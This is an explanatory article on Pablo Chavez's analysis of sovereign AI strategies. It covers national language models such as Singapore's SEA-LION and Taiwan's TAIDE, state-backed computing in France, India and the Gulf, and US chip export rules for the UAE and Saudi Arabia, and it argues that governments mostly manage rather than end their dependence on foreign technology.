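# Pablo Chavez on sovereign AI: national strategies and dependence on foreign technology

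## What Chavez argues and where the argument came from

Under a sovereign AI policy, a government aims to have domestic organisations develop, run and control the country's AI models and the infrastructure and data behind them. Dozens of governments have adopted such policies since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, funding national language models, supercomputers and cheap computing time for local researchers. An AI system needs several layers of technology, called the AI stack: chips, data centres and cloud services, models, data, and applications. A country can own one layer and still buy the others from abroad.

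In an essay for Lawfare, a US site on law and national security, the technology policy analyst Pablo Chavez examined how much independence that leaves. Chavez (2024) concluded in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* that governments pursuing sovereign AI are mostly managing their dependence on foreign technology, and that few if any can end it.

Chavez holds fellowships at two Washington research centres, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CNAS's profile *Pablo Chavez*, he ran Google Cloud's global public policy team from 2018 to 2022, after earlier policy jobs at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, and now also advises companies on AI and cloud policy. This background matters because American cloud companies stand to lose customers wherever a government takes sovereignty literally. Chavez states in his newsletter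 posts, including *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI* (2026), that the views are his own and that the organisations he is affiliated with neither fund nor direct them.

### Digital solidarity and the "vassal" forecast

The argument began with cloud computing. By 2022 France and other democracies had embraced digital sovereignty, the idea that a state should control digital technology because so much of politics, the economy and defence depends on it. In *Toward Digital Solidarity*, Chavez (2022) called digital sovereignty more of a slogan than a strategy, and pointed out that China and Russia used the same language to justify closing off their networks. He proposed digital solidarity instead, in which democracies would seek technological self-determination through alliances with one another and keep enough suppliers competing that no member got locked into dependence on another.

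France was the main case. French officials disliked the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that lets US law enforcement compel US companies to hand over data they store overseas. In May 2021 ministers announced a "Trusted Cloud" label for companies selling to the public sector and critical industries. To earn it, a provider had to meet the national cybersecurity agency's security standard, keep its servers in France and have European owners. To work within these rules, Microsoft agreed to license its cloud technology to Bleu, a new company that Orange and Capgemini would own. Google planned a venture in which the French defence and aerospace group Thales would hold the majority and manage the encryption keys. Chavez was running Google Cloud's policy team when Google announced that deal. The French cloud market therefore already had the arrangement he later found all over AI, in which local companies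 own services that run on American technology.

Chavez thought the two ventures might become models for cooperation or cautionary tales. He was uneasy when the French agency later barred non-EU shareholders from owning more than 39 percent of a provider, but he did not dismiss the fears behind the policy. European officials were then discussing what would happen if American sanctions cut a European bank off from its American cloud. Chavez proposed making data and software easy to move between providers, so that no customer depended on a single vendor or country. He also proposed a US–EU agreement to limit what American investigators could demand.

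A year later he turned to AI itself. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and technologist in Beijing, had predicted in 2018 that some countries would have to become vassal states of the United States or China, giving them data and obedience in return for economic help. Chavez (2023) replied in *Vassals vs. Rivals* that more than two countries were already competing in AI. Singapore, the United Kingdom and Canada made up the rest of the top five in one global ranking of AI capacity. India ranked 14th overall and second for talent. It was held back by its infrastructure, which ranked 59th and which it was spending money to improve.

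Rankings like these are fairly weak evidence, since a country ranked fifth may still be unable to do without the country ranked first. Chavez partly conceded this. The United States and China together produced about half of the significant AI research counted by one tracker, and 57 percent of the AI companies founded in 2022 were American or Chinese. He acknowledged that the other countries might turn out to be competing in name only.

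Chavez was more confident in describing how governments were trying to compete. Some were building their own large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, as the United Arab Emirates did with Falcon. France was backing a national champion, the start-up Mistral, whose 105 million euro launch round included a public investment bank. Others wanted to become hubs that attract researchers and capital, or were adding to their computing infrastructure. India was assembling national data sets that foreign companies might one day pay to use. Even so, these efforts often relied on foreign technology. The Emirati team trained Falcon on Amazon's cloud, and Chavez thought most countries were generally willing to rely on American cloud companies. He had less to offer poorer countries. He expected them to start as customers of foreign AI and look for a niche, and he thought some could still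 end up as the vassals Lee described.

In both essays Chavez wanted Washington to steer its allies away from digital sovereignty. By late 2024 he assumed sovereign AI would happen anyway and thought the United States should learn to work with it.

### The November 2024 essay

Chavez starts with two direct strategies. A government can develop AI models or acquire compute, the processing power that trains and runs them. Both are usually part of a wider effort that includes regulation, research funding, support for domestic companies and recruiting talent. His table of model builders lists Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the UAE. His table of compute buyers lists Brazil, Canada, Denmark, the EU, France, India and Japan. Fourteen entries are a small basis for a general claim, and several were still plans. The Dutch and Spanish teams had not released their models,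 and Canada was consulting on what to buy.

The classification is also loose. Chavez writes that the model projects "do not necessarily fall into clear categories", and his table shows this. Some teams trained a model from scratch. Taiwan's TAIDE adapts Llama, a family of models that Meta lets others download and modify, and Singapore's SEA-LION project has done both. The French and German governments had supported funding rounds for the private companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha, but Chavez leaves these out of the table, although he thinks such cases may matter as much or more. In 2024 he had no rule for deciding when state support makes something a state project, which anyone counting sovereign AI projects would need.

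He is more definite about motives. Model builders most often cite language, since officials fear that LLMs trained mainly on English will crowd out other languages. Culture is a related motive, and the Swedish developers, for example, trained their GPT-SW3 models partly on a free archive of the country's literature. Another is the fear of losing access to foreign technology. The documentation for Japan's Fugaku-LLM lists independence from such technology as a goal, and Australia's national science agency warned that foreign models could become too expensive, disappear or change abruptly. Governments also hope for economic growth, mostly by turning their countries into hubs, and for a seat in international talks on AI rules, which members of the G7 and other leading AI countries had largely kept to themselves. Investing in compute also lets governments decide who gets it, so that researchers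 and start-ups are not priced out. Hardly any government mentioned defence, but Chavez suspects it was also a consideration, and cites the French Armed Forces Ministry's plan for a classified AI supercomputer.

His list had changed by February 2026. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) names six pressures: keeping sensitive data under domestic jurisdiction, keeping critical services running through disruptions, security and oversight under national law, economic development, avoiding dependence on a single provider, and preserving language and culture. Language has moved from first to last, though he does not present the list as a ranking. A seat in AI governance is no longer included, and four of the six pressures concern what a foreign government or supplier might do. Chavez says governments had by then become much more open about wanting alternatives to foreign technology.

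Chavez was puzzled at first that all seven teams in the 2024 model projects had released their models openly or meant to, since this seems at odds with keeping control. He explains that openness serves the projects' motives fairly well. A free model spreads the language it was made for, gives local users a substitute if a foreign company withdraws its own, and wins influence abroad, as Spain hopes to do in Latin America.

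The essay's main finding is how much of this technology is foreign. Six of the seven model projects used chips from Nvidia, an American company. The exception, Fugaku-LLM, set out to avoid foreign technology and got further than the others, running on Fujitsu processors in a Japanese supercomputer. Teams that adapted an existing model mostly started from Meta's Llama. Singapore distributes SEA-LION through American platforms, and even the upgrade of France's state-owned Jean Zay supercomputer, which a French supplier managed, was essentially a purchase of Nvidia chips. The US government could also interfere with such purchases, and had at times slowed exports of advanced chips to the UAE for fear that they would leak to China. Chavez thought controls of this kind might draw some countries into closer partnership with the United States and push others towards Chinese suppliers.

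He concludes from this that sovereign AI is "often more about managing dependencies than eliminating them". He compares the stack governments are building to a Jenga tower. It gives them enough control and knowledge to react when technology, markets or politics change, but much less than the full control India has over its satellite navigation system. A national model may be one option among several for local organisations, and a national supercomputer lets ministers direct computing time to projects they care about. Neither the United States nor China has complete control, though both are far closer to it than almost any other country.

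Stated that way, the thesis is hard to refute because no country makes everything it uses. It is interesting only when combined with a judgement about whether the control a government gains is worth the money. In the 2024 essay, Chavez lists benefits that sovereign projects could bring, such as talent, fairer access to compute and examples of ethical development, but doesn't show that any project had yet delivered them.

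His main worry about the trend is fragmentation. If governments began to require the use of approved national models, as Chinese regulations already do, this could lead to censorship and propaganda, less cooperation across borders and more friction between states. To prevent this, he proposed an AI Cooperation Forum, which the United States would set up with allies and partners. Members would develop their own sovereign AI while sharing what they learned in regular meetings and working groups, investing in joint projects and transferring technology under common security rules. The proposal returns to the idea of digital solidarity but makes room for sovereign projects. Chavez addressed it to the incoming Trump administration and left the forum's membership and funding open.

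Others have since come to much the same view. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) find that almost no country can achieve sovereignty over the full stack. They recommend "managed interdependence", which means mapping the dependencies layer by layer, fixing the ones that can be fixed, and spreading the rest over several suppliers and partners. They develop the method further than Chavez does and warn more bluntly that public money may go into systems that nobody uses. CSET has published a framework of "partial sovereignty", which sorts countries first by why they want sovereign AI (national interest, technological sovereignty or soft power) and then by which layers they try to control. Its cases are the United States, China, France, India and Singapore. The framework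 is more useful for comparing countries than Chavez's two strategies because it separates the aim from the means. Chavez's own label, which he applied to India in February 2026, is "hybrid sovereignty", meaning local ownership or oversight of some layers combined with foreign technology or control in others. A paper that CSET summarises on its site uses the same term. These sources do agree with Chavez, but they are not fully independent of him or of each other's funders and institutions. Tanner and colleagues thank Chavez for his input, CSET is one of his two institutional homes, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon or its cloud arm are donors to both institutes behind the Brookings report.

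### From two tables to an index

Chavez kept counting government-backed projects after 2024, though his early totals are rough. In his February 2026 Lawfare essay, he says he tracked about 40 in 2024, across some 30 countries. In *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*, which he wrote the same week, he gives the 2024 figure as about 50. Both texts put the total at around 130 by early 2026. The Lawfare essay describes the growth from 40 as more than a tripling, but it is closer to two and a half times if the starting figure is 50.

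In April 2026 CNAS replaced these private tallies with a public database, the Sovereign AI Index, which Chavez wrote with his colleagues Vivek Chilukuri and Ruby Scanlon. It leaves out the United States and China. The methodology memo for CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) supplies the rule that the 2024 essay lacked, and a project has to pass three tests:

- The government must back it with a formal document, such as a contract or a published strategy, and with a real contribution in money, land, computing time or staff. Praise in a press release does not count.
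- It must treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset for security, the economy, or language and culture.
- It must involve a substantive investment in infrastructure, models or data. Where budgets are public, the floor is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data.

Infrastructure must also be located in the country or region concerned, and every project must have started, or received new AI investment, since December 2022. Ordinary purchases of commercial AI services do not qualify. If a government publishes no budget, the researchers estimate the project's scale from the hardware or the size of the model, which involves some judgment.

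The Index launched with 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, using data as of January 2026 (Chavez, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, 2026). By June it held 184 projects in 67 countries (CNAS, *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026). Forty percent of the countries back only one project. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, according to the Index's main page, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. The investment totals include both money already spent and money that governments have only announced.

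The important number for Chavez's argument is the share of projects with foreign partners. Of the roughly 170 national infrastructure and model projects, which exclude data projects, about 63 percent disclose at least one foreign partner. Four-fifths of those include an American company, so about half of the 170 have a known American partner. CNAS counts any organisation whose technology a project critically depends on as a partner, even if the two have no signed agreement, so a project that depends on Nvidia chips has Nvidia as a partner.

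The remaining 37 percent disclose no foreign partner, but some may still have one, so the figure of half is best read as a minimum. For South Korea's A.X K1, a large model from a consortium under SK Telecom, the Index lists eleven partners, all South Korean, but the same entry records that the consortium trained the model on more than a thousand Nvidia chips. The partners listed for Spain's planned health supercomputer are all Spanish or EU, but its chips are "not specified". CNAS itself finds it hard to imagine a computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology.

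The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner was 31 percent in April, and it has risen because roughly half of the projects added since January have none listed. Part of the rise may be genuine, since models trained from scratch now make up about 40 percent of all model projects, a new high. But some newer projects may simply not have chosen their suppliers yet.

The partner count also gives every kind of dependence equal weight. CNAS correctly argues that a government which builds a national data centre to avoid American clouds has only moved its exposure to another layer of the American stack, but the new exposure takes longer to cause harm. A government that owns its Nvidia chips can keep using them if Washington stops selling, while a customer who reaches a model through an American company's servers can lose it the same day. The government still cannot replace or upgrade its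 chips without American permission, and this longer-term problem is the one Chavez heard governments worrying about in Delhi.

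## National language models: Singapore and Taiwan

Many governments that back national language models start from one that a foreign company has released. If the supplier cuts the country off, a downloaded model keeps working but goes out of date, as a purchased chip does. Chavez's main example of a sovereign model is Singapore's SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), which AI Singapore, a national research programme, launched in late 2023. SEA-LION's starting point has changed several times since then.

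Chavez gives the budget as about $52 million, but not all of it was for SEA-LION. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025), a Singaporean minister, described a S$70 million programme for two national models, SEA-LION and MERaLiON. The SEA-LION team set out to cover 11 languages, including Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian. The 11 also include English and Chinese, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Speaking in Code* (2025). Within days of the launch, the Chinese company Alibaba released a rival for the same region. Alibaba now supplies SEA-LION with base models.

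AI Singapore trained version 1 from scratch, meaning that developers started with random parameters, the numbers that determine a model's output, and adjusted them by having the model predict the next word across a huge body of text. Version 1 came in sizes from 3 to 7 billion parameters and was trained on 980 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Chavez cites outside estimates of 1.8 trillion parameters and 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best public model. The team hoped its choice of text would give the model an advantage. Southeast Asian content made up 13 percent of the training data, compared with 0.5 percent for Meta's Llama 2, AI Singapore's Leslie Teo told Computer Weekly.

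In the comparison Chavez reported in 2024, GPT-4 was much better than SEA-LION overall, but SEA-LION was better at sentiment analysis (judging the emotional tone of a text) in Southeast Asian languages. Although both models are now obsolete, the result shows that a model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-4 could outperform it on a narrow task with the right data.

For version 2, the team stopped training from scratch and built on Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters. It first did continued pretraining, which trained the existing model to predict the next word in Southeast Asian text. It then did instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good answers. Version 2 generally beat other open models in the region's languages. For version 3, in November 2024, the team trained Google's Gemma 2 on about 200 billion tokens of text in regional languages, English and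 computer code, roughly a fifth of version 1's total. The team liked Gemma's vocabulary and its performance for its size, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*. It also made a version 3 from Llama 3.1.

### SEA-LION's move to Qwen

In October 2025 AI Singapore added a version 4 of SEA-LION based on Alibaba's Qwen3. It trained the model on another 100 billion tokens in seven regional languages and then on about 8 million question-and-answer pairs, according to its model documentation, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025). The model ranked first among open models under 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* reports that an earlier version 4, based on Gemma 3, ranked fourth of 55 models overall and first for Tamil and Filipino. These are good results, but AI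 Singapore runs SEA-HELM itself, and the companies publicising the rankings supplied the base models.

AI Singapore has released no version 4 based on Llama, but alongside the Qwen version it has kept using Gemma and has added Apertus, a Swiss model. Press reports that treated the Qwen version as a switch from Meta to Alibaba, such as TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), were therefore half right. AI Singapore's head of partnerships, Mark Pereira, told Thian in *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* that the team planned to extend this "multi-architectural strategy". In Chavez's terms, the team is managing its dependence by spreading it over several suppliers.

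The newest version, 4.5, came out on 20 May 2026, as team member Montalan (2026) announced. Its variants are based on Qwen3.6 and a small Gemma 4 model. For the Qwen variant, the team did no continued pretraining. Instead, it merged models and used distillation, training the model to imitate a larger Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. AI Singapore's contribution to this variant was therefore the regional examples, the tests and a final stage of training, whereas in 2023 it had trained the whole model. AI Singapore's documentation, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, contains no scores and refers users to the online leaderboard.

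This variant also covers fewer languages: AI Singapore trained it on seven regional languages, leaving out Khmer and Lao, which were in the original set. The team works with local partners on "offspring models" for languages with little available text. These languages most need a sovereign model if its main purpose is to protect languages that global models neglect.

### Taiwan and the wrong National Day

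Taiwan's government had a more pointed cultural motive. It wanted to give citizens an alternative to Chinese chatbots, which must by law adhere to "core socialist" values. In 2023 it launched the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, or TAIDE, with $7.4 million. The developers further trained Meta's Llama 2, and later Llama 3, on Taiwanese government and media texts.

Chavez illustrates the danger with a different Taiwanese model. Academia Sinica, the national academy, released a test version of a model for traditional Chinese text in 2023. When asked "What is National Day?", it gave China's national day, 1 October, instead of Taiwan's, 10 October. The developers blamed unexpected uses and hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Chavez thinks training data from China probably made such mistakes worse.

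This example supports the motive for national models but weakens the case for them, since the model that made the mistake was Taiwanese. The mistake came from the text the model had learned from, and a government that adapts a foreign model does not choose most of that model's training text. The SEA-LION developers had complained of a "West Coast American bias" in American models. By building on Qwen, they risk a Chinese bias instead, and distillation from a larger Qwen model could add to it. The tests AI Singapore lists for version 4.5 cover cultural knowledge and toxic language, but none is designed to detect political bias.

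### What open weights protect

Nearly all these projects publish their models' weights, the trained parameters, for others to download. Chavez explains this partly by comparing governments to companies, which choose open models because the provider of a closed model can change it, rewrite the terms or end the service. A government that builds on an open model is protected from the same risks. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that by January 2026, 43 of the 50 model projects in CNAS's Sovereign AI Index had released their weights or promised to, and only three were clearly closed.

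Chavez is right about models already on a government's own machines, because the supplier can't switch them off and local developers can go on adapting them for years. But Meta's licence restricts some commercial uses of Llama and of the SEA-LION versions based on it, while the Qwen variant of SEA-LION 4.5 has the permissive MIT licence. Meta also hasn't released Llama's training data, and David Lam argues in Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* that this makes the model harder to trust in critical sectors.

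SEA-LION 4.5 got its ability to reason, write software, interpret images and handle very long documents from Alibaba's Qwen3.6. If Alibaba stopped releasing new Qwen models, AI Singapore would keep what it already had, but it would have to find such improvements elsewhere or fall behind.

In spring 2026 this looked like a real possibility. After safety reviews, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called the company's new Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and Alibaba was also signalling a more closed approach. Meta changed course in August, and the governments that rely on Llama made neither decision. The company released an open model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, as reported in Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

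So open weights turn a sudden loss into a gradual one, which helps because it leaves time to switch to another base model. AI Singapore is well placed to switch because it can reuse its regional text and tests with any new base. In *SEA-LION*, Ng, Nguyen, Huang and colleagues (2025) also published the training data and scripts for version 3 so that others could repeat the work. Some countries have built on SEA-LION directly, as Indonesia did with Sahabat-AI. Chavez lists Sahabat-AI among the models based on Llama, which shows how dependence on one American company can pass through a second country to a third.

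### Llama, Mistral and Qwen

Llama is the most common base for national models, but its share depends on whether one counts projects or uses. CNAS found it in 14 of the 25 projects that disclosed a base by June 2026, or 56 percent. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, which uses data to January, Llama accounts for 14 of 36 uses, or 39 percent. The second figure is lower because a project that builds on three models counts three times. The count by project better shows how many projects would need a different base if Meta stopped releasing models. Llama's total was 14 in both counts, so it seems to have gained little or nothing in the first half of 2026.

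Models from the French company Mistral accounted for 7 of the 36 uses, compared with 6 for Google's Gemma and 5 for Qwen. Chavez found no new project based on Mistral's models after Poland's PLLuM in February 2025, despite Europe's enthusiasm for sovereignty. European governments increasingly backed models trained from scratch instead, including Apertus, Spain's ALIA and the EU's OpenEuroLLM.

Chavez counts one Qwen-based project before 2025, SEA-LION in the last quarter of 2023, and one more in each quarter of 2025. The 2023 date is wrong, because SEA-LION's models that year were not built on an existing model and the team adopted Qwen only in 2025. The error probably arose because the CNAS Index records each project by its announcement date, whatever base the developers adopt later. With this correction, all five uses fall in 2025, so Qwen spread more suddenly than Chavez describes.

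Of the other four projects, two are in Thailand, one is in Uganda and one is in the UAE, which released its K2-Think model a few months after announcing a major data-centre project with American companies. Egypt had joined them by mid-2026, and Kazakhstan built its national model with help from another Chinese company, 01.AI, as CNAS reports. *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) reports that in September the Saudi-backed company Humain presented an Arabic model built by China's MiniMax. Chavez estimated that Chinese models could be the base for about a quarter of new national models by the end of 2027 if Qwen kept up its pace. That estimate is little more than a guess because there are so few cases, but close ties with Washington have clearly not kept governments from using Chinese models.

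### Training from scratch

Training a model from scratch avoids reliance on another developer's next release. CNAS counts 21 such projects as of June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. That is a third of the roughly 63 model projects it tracks, which does not match the record 40 percent that CNAS reported in August without giving counts. The higher figure may include projects that train one model from scratch and adapt another. There were four of these in January, and adding them to June's 21 would give 25 of 63, or 40 percent. But the January share was already 42 percent with those four included, and 34 percent without them. Either way, the published counts show no rise in the share during 2026, though the number of projects grew quickly before that.

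South Korea's A.X K1, from December 2025, is the best example of a national model that is large and trained from scratch rather than adapted from an American one. SK Telecom's consortium trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, ten times as many as were used for SEA-LION's first version. It has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion for any given token, which makes it cheaper to run. The weights are free for commercial use. But few governments have a company like SK Telecom to buy the Nvidia chips for such a project. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models in the Index have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, has 2.8 trillion.

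CNAS accepts that all the from-scratch models in its Index are far behind the best ones, and Tan said SEA-LION was not competing on global leaderboards. They defend paying for a model that is worse than one a government could download for free by arguing that it only has to be good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino, for example, adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the result was better at this than Meta's Llama Scout. Comparing Apertus with an open model is fair, because the canton needs a model it can run itself to keep confidential text in-house. But Llama Scout is only one such model, and CNAS mentions no comparison with Qwen or Gemma.

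Usage is a harder test for these models, and Lam considers low usage the main risk for any government paying for one. The evidence for SEA-LION is encouraging but thin. Pereira says it has helped migrant workers in Thailand with legal disputes by picking up cultural context as well as translating. Google DeepMind claims that millions of people use the Gemma-based version, but Google has an interest in a high number. Adequate models may at least be getting cheaper. Pak-Sun Ting, whose Hong Kong company Votee AI trained a Cantonese model for around $250,000, told Gordon that governments don't need the most powerful models, though he hopes to sell to them.

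A model trained from scratch can also be useful to other governments. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Chavez suggested that countries that train their own models could add to the supply of open models if American and Chinese companies released fewer. AI Singapore has already built a version of SEA-LION on Apertus. At 8 billion parameters, it is much smaller than the largest versions built on Qwen and Gemma, but its base model comes from neither an American nor a Chinese company.

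## State-backed computing: France, India and the Gulf

Training or adapting a national model requires chips, and governments get access to them in different ways. The French state owns a supercomputer and allocates time on it. The Indian government subsidises time on machines that private companies run. In the Gulf, state-backed companies pay for and host data centres, while American firms supply the technology and often operate it. All of these projects depend on American chips, but they differ in who decides how to use the chips and who could disable them.

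### Jean Zay and the question of scale

In 2024 the French government spent about $44 million upgrading Jean Zay, its supercomputer near Paris. The French company Eviden managed the work, which added 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips. Hugging Face, an American AI company, and others had already used the machine to train Bloom, an open multilingual model. Denmark's new Gefion supercomputer has 1,528 of the same chips and cost about $100 million. France got nearly as many for less than half the price, presumably because it was adding to an existing machine.

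Chavez doubted that public projects of this size could replace private infrastructure, at least for training large models. Microsoft planned to install 25,000 advanced chips in its French data centres by the end of 2025, and the Jean Zay upgrade amounts to 5.8 percent of that number. He also noted that EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, had up to about $2 billion for AI, roughly half of it from member states. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had together spent more than $100 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure in the first six months of 2024. EuroHPC's budget was about 2 percent of that.

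The chip comparison is fairer, since both sets of chips are in France, though it leaves out the chips Jean Zay already had. The budget comparison understates the gap because the EU money covers several years and the company spending covers only half a year. If the EU spread its $2 billion over four years, it would spend $500 million a year, or a quarter of one percent of what the companies were spending at their 2024 pace. But the companies were building for customers worldwide, which the EU was not trying to do.

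The gap has grown since. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reported in October 2026 that the same four companies planned up to $740 billion in capital spending for the year. Governments also announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, according to CNAS. But outside the ten biggest spenders, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

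A small public machine can still train a respectable model. The Index records that SK Telecom trained South Korea's A.X K1 on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, and the main training run took about 73 days. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, so the Jean Zay upgrade has roughly enough chips for the same job. The UAE used only about 256 H100s for its newest Falcon model as of late 2024. But a run like SK Telecom's would occupy the whole French upgrade for about ten weeks, and other users would have to wait.

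A government that owns a computer can decide for itself who gets to use it first. Canadian officials, for example, hoped to support ideas that might otherwise go unfunded. Chavez concedes that regulation could in theory address the price and availability of private computing. A government could also pay for time on computers it doesn't own.

### India's subsidised chips

India has chosen to pay for computing time through a scheme called Common Compute Capacity, which allocates subsidised computing across several providers. The scheme is part of the IndiaAI Mission, led by the electronics and IT ministry. When Chavez first described it in 2024, the ministry was still inviting companies to apply. The ministry wanted 10,000 chips, nearly seven times as many as France had just bought, and Chavez estimated the cost at $250 million to $300 million.

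Besides providing chips, the mission runs AIKosha, a collection of Indian data sets with access controls and a test environment, and funds Indian-language models from BharatGen and Sarvam AI. One ministry can therefore give the same team data, money and computing time. Chavez argues that this gives the government a growing say in who gets AI resources, on what terms and for what purposes, even though American chips and software remain central to the Indian stack. He calls this combination a hybrid sovereignty posture.

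India is less exposed than France to the failure of any one machine or supplier, but it depends on private companies to keep buying new chips and offering them to the scheme. Start-ups that miss out on an allocation can turn to American cloud companies, which run several data-centre regions in India. Chavez describes the powers the government has acquired but gives no figures for how much computing time the scheme has allocated or to whom, so his account does not show how well the government uses those powers.

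### Four deals in the Gulf

Chavez had already used the phrase "hybrid sovereignty" for the Gulf, where the mix is quite different. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) examines four deals between American companies and two local ones, G42 and Humain. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, the country's leading AI company, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain. The table shows how the deals stood in October 2025.

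| Deal | Owner of the site | Operator of the AI systems | US oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42, UAE | G42 | Microsoft | Export licence and a binding agreement between the companies |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle and other US firms (expected) | US–UAE framework, details unsettled; no chip licence disclosed |
| AWS–Humain, Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | AWS for the cloud, Humain for its own models | Ordinary export controls; no licence disclosed |
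| Nvidia–Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | Ordinary export controls; no licence disclosed |

Microsoft's deal has the tightest rules. In April 2024 it invested $1.5 billion in G42, took a board seat and got G42 to move much of its infrastructure to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is, despite its name, a contract between the two companies, negotiated with input from both governments. The unpublished agreement commits G42 to security standards and safeguards against diverting the technology. A joint committee is supposed to check compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. Although the agreement did not require it, G42 also removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. The contract appears to cover only the systems Microsoft operates, so G42 can run other projects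 outside it.

Stargate UAE is much larger. G42 is paying for a cluster of data centres that will draw 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, as the first part of a 5-gigawatt campus. Emirati companies provide the land, money and buildings, while OpenAI, Oracle and others are expected to run the models and cloud services. Under a preliminary agreement with Washington, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE.

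In Saudi Arabia, Humain and Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, announced a joint investment of more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone" where AWS would operate the cloud. Humain's deal with Nvidia gives the Saudis more control. It was to begin with 18,000 chips in data centres that Humain would own and run, and Saudi officials described them as a sovereign asset for training national models.

Microsoft could cut off a customer that rents computing from its Abu Dhabi cloud, even though the servers are in the UAE. Humain, like the French state, owns its chips and would keep the ones it already had if new supplies stopped.

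Chavez wrote the brief with American interests in mind, so he regards Humain's independence as a risk. He worries about what he calls drift, in which an operator with 100,000 licensed chips might add a few thousand more, then extra power, then another building, until the site was far larger than anything American officials had reviewed. He also worries that a country training models on its own infrastructure would set its own rules for data and military use, even if no chip ever reached China. A Saudi official would probably see that control as the purpose of the project. Finally, Chavez warns that Gulf money, which helps finance American AI companies, could sway their behaviour and Washington's export decisions.

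To keep American influence, Chavez recommends clear rules for deciding which countries get advanced chips. These would take into account a country's alignment with the United States, its planned use of the chips, its institutions' ability to enforce safeguards and the size of the deployment. An agreement between governments would set the outer limits, such as a ceiling on computing capacity, and contracts like Microsoft's would govern daily operations. Large or risky data centres might have to join an existing pre-clearance programme that gives American officials audit and inspection rights. He also wants more export-control staff, AI officers in key embassies, and the AI Cooperation Forum he proposed in 2024.

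The list is sensible, but parts of it conflict. Chavez wants audits and inspections, but he also wants deals to move fast enough that buyers don't turn to Huawei or Alibaba. No Gulf operator appeared to have joined the pre-clearance programme by then, perhaps, he thought, because its requirements were too strict. He also doubts that the Gulf approach would work elsewhere, since few democracies can commit billions within months.

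### Licences since the brief

The first big approvals came a month later, in November 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Commerce attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). G42's allowance was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the preliminary plan. Humain had said earlier the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*), so its allowance was less than 6 percent of that.

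In July 2026 Washington went much further for the UAE by letting the Emirati government, G42 and G42's cloud company Core42 import advanced AI chips without a licence. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), gives the same exemption to Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI in the UAE. In return the UAE reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Other Emirati companies still need licences, and all buyers remain subject to restrictions on certain end uses, such as training models for Chinese military intelligence.

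Under the rule, G42 and Core42 will lose their licence-free status unless they "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or successfully apply to keep it. The rule does not define what becoming a US company means, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes. But on any reading, the United States is offering the UAE's national champion easier access to American chips in exchange for becoming less Emirati. The Emirati government's access has no such deadline, though it does not extend to state-owned companies.

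Approving named buyers in advance resembles what Chavez recommended, and Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become a template for other countries. But the rule falls short of his advice because Commerce will judge new applicants case by case, so they cannot know beforehand whether they qualify. It also does not specify how many chips each approved buyer may have, so it does not address his concern about drift. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, a former Commerce official told Freifeld (2026) that there would no longer be room for debate within the administration about companies like G42.

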